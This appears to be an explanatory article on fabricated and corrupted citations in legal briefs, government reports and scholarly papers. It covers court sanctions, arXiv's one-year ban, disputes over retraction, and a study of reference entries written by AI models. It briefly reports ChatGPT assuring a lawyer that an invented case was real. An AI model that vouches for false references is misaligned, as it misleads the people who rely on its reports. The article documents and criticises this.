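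A Delaware case concerned how far a lawyer is responsible for a brief that someone else wrote. Out-of-state lawyers often work with local counsel, who are admitted in the court and may file papers for them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors. LoDuca had also filed a colleague's work, but he then swore to the truth of an affidavit he knew nothing about.

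Courts have also punished lawyers for false corrections. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each for passing off nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations as typing errors. In another Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer responded to a challenge by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations, but he left in place his false account of the cases, which were real. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

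The largest sum in Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon dispute in which the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that depended on them. The court called this a coverup. The median among the 158 entries with a dollar figure was $3,000, and some of those figures are the other side's legal fees. Several courts have said that an early and full admission would have reduced the penalty, but the effect of candour is hard to isolate because the number of fabrications also varies from case to case.

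Fines are also less common than headlines suggest. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counts monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US entries from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the first 668 from 2026 (9%). The 2026 share could rise, since courts sometimes set the penalty in a later order.

### What lawyers now certify

Rule 11 already makes every signature a certification, including those of people without lawyers. Courts disagree about whether they need anything more specific. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use in all its cases and decided against it. In the case of the two immigration lawyers, the Ninth Circuit required certification from their firm alone, for two years.

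Some court rules now address citations directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a 2026 change to one state's court rules (No. SC2026-0673) that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This wording clearly covers fabricated and corrupted references. It may also cover unsupported citations, depending on how courts read "accurately", and Rule 11 and its state counterparts can cover many of those it misses.

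Lawyers have the same duty to check citations whichever tool they use. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit said that the risk of error remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the software. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task, but it is advisory. A lawyer who relied on it to justify skipping the check would still have to satisfy Rule 11.

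### Reports by governments and their consultants

Several people usually read an official report before it is published, including the officials who commissioned it. These readers have also missed invented sources. The organisation responsible has confirmed using AI in some cases, but in others the evidence of AI use is indirect.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan, which it published in May 2025. Six months later the Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the works cited in the plan did not exist. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the report, but had used it selectively to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by the report's findings.

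Deloitte had a similar episode in Australia weeks earlier. The government there had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published it in July. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a book credited to a colleague who had never written it. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version appeared in October with a new disclosure that the team had used a GPT-4o model, though the disclosure did not attribute the false references to the model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department said that the recommendations were unchanged.

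ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted even less. Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences checked one of its threat reports and found 26 faulty footnotes out of 492, Der Spiegel reported in early 2026. ENISA said it had used AI for minor editorial revisions. A faulty web address can belong to a real document, so the 26 footnotes are not necessarily invented sources. If an editing tool altered working links, these would be corrupted references.

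In May 2025, a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released its "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment. Within a week, the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the cited works did not appear to exist and that the assessment had misdescribed some real ones. An epidemiologist credited with one of the seven said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the notes contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software. This is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to collect references, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT invented those seven. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version.

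South Africa's cabinet had approved a draft national AI policy for public comment when the news site News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic sources did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft in April 2026. He said the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations, which is likely but still an inference. His response was the most severe of the five, since the other documents stayed in use, either after corrections or with their findings intact.

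### Who has a reason to check

Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to report that they could not find the cases in Mata's brief. They had a motive to check, because discrediting the brief helped their client, and checking was easy, because a published decision has a fixed place in a numbered series. The judge could then demand copies and punish a named person. The Newfoundland plan was public for six months before anyone reported its false references, and no reader had a comparable stake in finding them. Rudge spotted the Australian error because he knew his colleague's work, and an invented article by a less familiar author might well have gone unnoticed.

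The court system's advantage depends on an opponent who checks the citations. In Mississippi both sides had relied on invented cases, and a litigant without a lawyer may not know how to look up a decision. Some judges have therefore required the other side to check as well. According to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026), courts have admonished lawyers who failed to notice and report fake citations in their opponents' filings. A government department that accepts a consultant's report has no opponent to check it, so it has to assign someone to do so before publication.

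## What checking do authors owe, and what should follow when it was not done?

Anyone who signs a text is responsible for every reference in it, whatever tool produced the reference. Courts hold lawyers to this norm, and research publishers hold authors to it. The norm exists because readers take a citation to mean that the evidence exists and that the author has consulted it. Neither is true when the reference is fabricated. If an author copies a real reference from a chatbot without opening the work, the evidence exists but the author hasn't consulted it, and readers can't tell.

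When arXiv announced its first policy on AI tools in 2023, it reasoned that a computer program cannot take responsibility for a paper. Its code of conduct, which FlowingData (2026) quotes, therefore makes each author fully responsible for the contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The ACM, a large computing society and publisher, does not allow authors to list AI tools as co-authors, according to the compilation *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*. Individual journals have similar rules, such as Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which follows the ACM and the Committee on Publication Ethics and allows AI tools to assist scholarly work but not replace it.

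### How to check a reference

A full check has five steps, and each catches a different fault:

1. Search for the title in an independent index, such as Crossref, PubMed or a library catalogue. If several indexes have no record of the work, the reference may well be fabricated.
2. Compare the title, authors, year and identifier with the record. A mismatch usually means a corrupted reference.
3. Open the work itself. This exposes ghost references that have found their way into an index.
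4. Find the passage that supports your sentence. If there isn't one, the citation is unsupported.
5. Look for a retraction notice on the publisher's page or in the Retraction Watch Database. A reference can pass the first four steps and still lead to a work that its publisher no longer stands behind.

A failed search does not prove that anyone invented the reference. Old books and local reports are often missing from indexes, and Times Higher Education's *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (2026) warns that people, tools and platforms can all introduce errors.

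One example of how the steps work is an editorial about academic freedom that the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published in their own journal in May 2026. At least nine of its 31 references were faulty, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. One of them credits "Decolonising Solidarity in Higher Education", a 2025 article in the *International Journal of Inclusive Education*, to Stevenson, Asamoah, Bouakkaz and Swanby.

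A search for the title finds a real article, so the reference passes the first step. It fails the second because the article is by Melanie Baak and her colleagues, which makes it a corrupted reference. The journal's own site is the safest place to do the third step, since many of the editorial's links were dead and others led to articles by different people. The fourth step shows that the editorial paraphrases Baak's article but credits the passage to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell. An author who looked for the passage could have replaced the Cantwell reference with a corrected one to Baak. For the fifth step, Retraction Watch mentions no retraction of Baak's article, though the publisher has retracted the editorial itself.

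Some authors stop checking once the DOI works, but a working DOI shows only that it belongs to some work. A model can attach a real identifier to the wrong paper, as with the ophthalmology study that Jeong found cited for vaccine efficacy. Publishers' own data can also be wrong. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) reports that many citations are linked to the wrong article, mainly because of the change from page numbers to article numbers. A dead link does not prove that a reference is fabricated, either. Tay followed one from an AI search tool and concluded that the index's record was almost certainly at fault.

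Asking the same model whether a reference is real is a poor check, because the patterns that led it to produce the reference also shape its answer. In the Mata case, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the fabricated "Varghese" was a real case, and it replied that it was.

Tay recommends a design in which the software labels each record it retrieves, the model cites the labels, and ordinary code rejects any label that does not match a retrieved record. He checked 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. An automatic checker matched 93 of them, and the other seven turned out to be real when he looked them up. The sample is small, and a reader still has to check whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it, because the script can't check that.

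### Correcting entries from authoritative records

Software can do much of the first two steps. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measures how much it helps. BibTeX is a text format for reference details, and many scientists paste BibTeX entries straight into their manuscripts. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they did so without checking.

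Rao and Callison-Burch chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, including highly cited, rarely cited and very recent ones. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author and asked for a BibTeX entry, with web search enabled. They compared nine fields in each of the 2,793 entries with authoritative records.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. They got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones, although they searched for nearly all of the recent ones. Often a model found the right paper and then apparently wrote the details from memory. Many of the errors were small, such as a missing issue number. But the author field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched, so fewer than half of the entries would probably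 have passed a stricter test.

In the second stage, a program called clibib fetched a database record for each paper, and the model revised its entry against that record. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the previously correct fields became wrong. The researchers also tried letting GPT-5 and Claude call clibib themselves while searching. That helped less and introduced errors into 4.8% of the previously correct fields.

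The revision test was easier than an author's real task, because clibib started with the right paper's web address, DOI or title, taken from the researchers' own data. An author with a doubtful reference has to find the right paper first. This head start may explain part of clibib's advantage over the version in which the models ran the search. Revision fully corrected only two of the 14 entries in which the model had largely described a different paper.

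Authors can avoid most of these errors by never letting a model write bibliography entries. The physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026) copies nearly every citation from INSPIRE, a physics database, and asks why arXiv doesn't automatically link each citation to a real paper and show an error when it can't. Such a system would stop most fabricated references before anyone read the paper. It would need exceptions for unpublished and unindexed works, and it wouldn't catch citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

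### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. His examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references, leftover chatbot remarks such as an offer to revise a summary, and a note telling the author to fill a table with the real numbers.

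The Next Web (2026) reports that moderators find the evidence, a section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later gave CERN Courier (2026) a milder account of what follows the ban. He said that authors can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed papers from some of them, depending on why they were suspended. It typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

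A fabricated reference is strong evidence that nobody opened the cited work and weaker evidence that a language model was involved. The doubt about a model's involvement matters less because the penalty is for failing to check, but it is a good reason to allow appeals. Dietterich concludes more broadly that such a paper can't be trusted at all. He told Nature that authors who miss such simple faults may have left other things unchecked too. That is a fair worry about a paper with a dozen fabrications, but one bad reference in an introduction is weak evidence of problems in the experiments.

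Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he says that thousands of papers with hallucinated references will probably reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they pursue only a few cases, authors have little reason to change. Automated checkers can't judge the cases because many of their flags are false.

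Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin replies that research has plenty of rules but too few ways of enforcing them. She thinks the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, and that legitimate authors can appeal. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature he had informal evidence that a few people produce much of the AI slop. If so, a few bans could remove much of it. But Yin and colleagues found that most of the growth on arXiv was in papers with only a few unmatched references, and those papers would be much harder to reduce with bans.

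Selective enforcement could also be unfair. Minas Karamanis, commenting on the 4gravitons post, predicted that a well-known professor would get an email and a second chance, while a postdoc from a less connected institution would be banned. 4gravitons agreed that enforcement would be uneven but thought authors were unlikely to trigger the ban by accident, because it requires such obvious evidence. This argument is more convincing for leftover chatbot remarks than for references, which careful authors sometimes copy from a bad source.

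Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, objects that banned researchers will publish elsewhere. Dietterich answers that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work.

arXiv typically holds every co-author responsible, and The Decoder reports fears that people could abuse the rule by listing co-authors falsely. Sigurðsson's reply is that joint responsibility applies only if everyone listed has consented. Adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and sanction the member responsible, though it might suspend that person as well.

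This protects people who never agreed to be authors, but not a statistician who agreed and never saw the final reference list. A year's ban is harsh for that person. Still, if only the person who pasted in the reference were liable, the other authors would have little reason to ask whether anyone had checked it. A sensible compromise would be to keep all authors responsible for correcting the paper but let each co-author appeal the ban.

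### Should journals retract the paper?

*The Lancet* published the audit by Topaz and his colleagues alongside a commentary by Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*. According to Retraction Watch, they think journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors accept responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

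David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, would decide whether to retract a paper based on the role the fabricated reference plays in supporting the results. He and Mohammad Hosseini drew that distinction in a paper. Topaz agrees, and would retract when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, but considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental ones.

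Suppose a clinical trial is sound, but its introduction cites a fabricated paper on how common the disease is. Bauchner and Rivara would have the journal retract the trial. Doctors would lose data that nobody has faulted, and the retraction would suggest that the findings were unreliable. Resnik and Topaz would have the journal correct the reference and leave the trial in place, which seems better. The best argument for retraction is deterrence, but its effect is uncertain, since the publicity around Mata did not stop other lawyers from citing invented cases.

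The urological surgery paper with 18 fabricated references out of 30 is much easier to judge. Bauchner and Rivara would retract it for containing any fabrications. The other side should also favor retraction, because readers can't tell what evidence the paper rests on, and Topaz himself used it as his example.

The dispute is therefore mostly about papers with one or two fabrications, which are the great majority. The role test is fairer for those papers, but it takes more work because an editor has to read the paper and decide what each reference supports. Review articles will also be retracted more often under this test, because their references are their main evidence. The audit found a fabrication rate 57% higher in reviews than in other papers.

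Fabricated references tend to occur together, so an editor who finds one should check the whole list before deciding that it is incidental. Editors who judge a bad citation by its role in the argument also have reason to look for real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. Citing a real paper that contradicts a key claim can do more damage than citing an invented one in the introduction.

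Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, says the publisher does not automatically treat fabricated references as research misconduct, because misconduct includes an element of intent and institutions are responsible for deciding whether it occurred. This is a good reason to be careful about accusing authors, but a journal can still retract an unreliable paper without finding that anyone meant to deceive.

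### What publishers have done

The consequences of a hallucinated reference currently depend heavily on when someone notices it. A single one in an arXiv submission can lead to a one-year ban. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with concerning references to their authors, and usually rejects them if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list. After publication, there are usually no consequences. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit. Some of those papers were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about many of the others, so the figure does not show that publishers refused to act.

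Publishers sometimes act after a case becomes public. Taylor & Francis retracted the academic freedom editorial on 12 November 2026, about two months after Retraction Watch first reported on it. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), the publisher had asked the authors for details to verify the references, and their answers did not resolve its concerns. Asking first is reasonable under either view of retraction, because it gives authors a chance to show they consulted real sources.

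Publicity did not have the same effect at Springer Nature. In November 2025 its *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper criticising PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research. One reference credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he had not written. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) notes that the last author was the journal's editor-in-chief. PubPeer users then listed five references that did not appear to exist. A year later the journal had still not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

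Springer Nature has acted more firmly in other cases. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that the publisher retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and a retracted article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist.

Retraction notices can also make it hard to tell how often papers are retracted for fabricated references. The *British Educational Research Journal* retracted 19 articles in 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic*, the association behind the journal blamed manipulated peer review and denied that the concerns of the independent researcher Stephen Vainker had prompted the retractions. Vainker complains in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* that it took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references.

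A correction or retraction may not reach the scholars whose names were misused. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to them directly. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah S. Richardson was surprised to get an email about a hallucinated citation involving her own work, though she had already seen such citations in her students' work.
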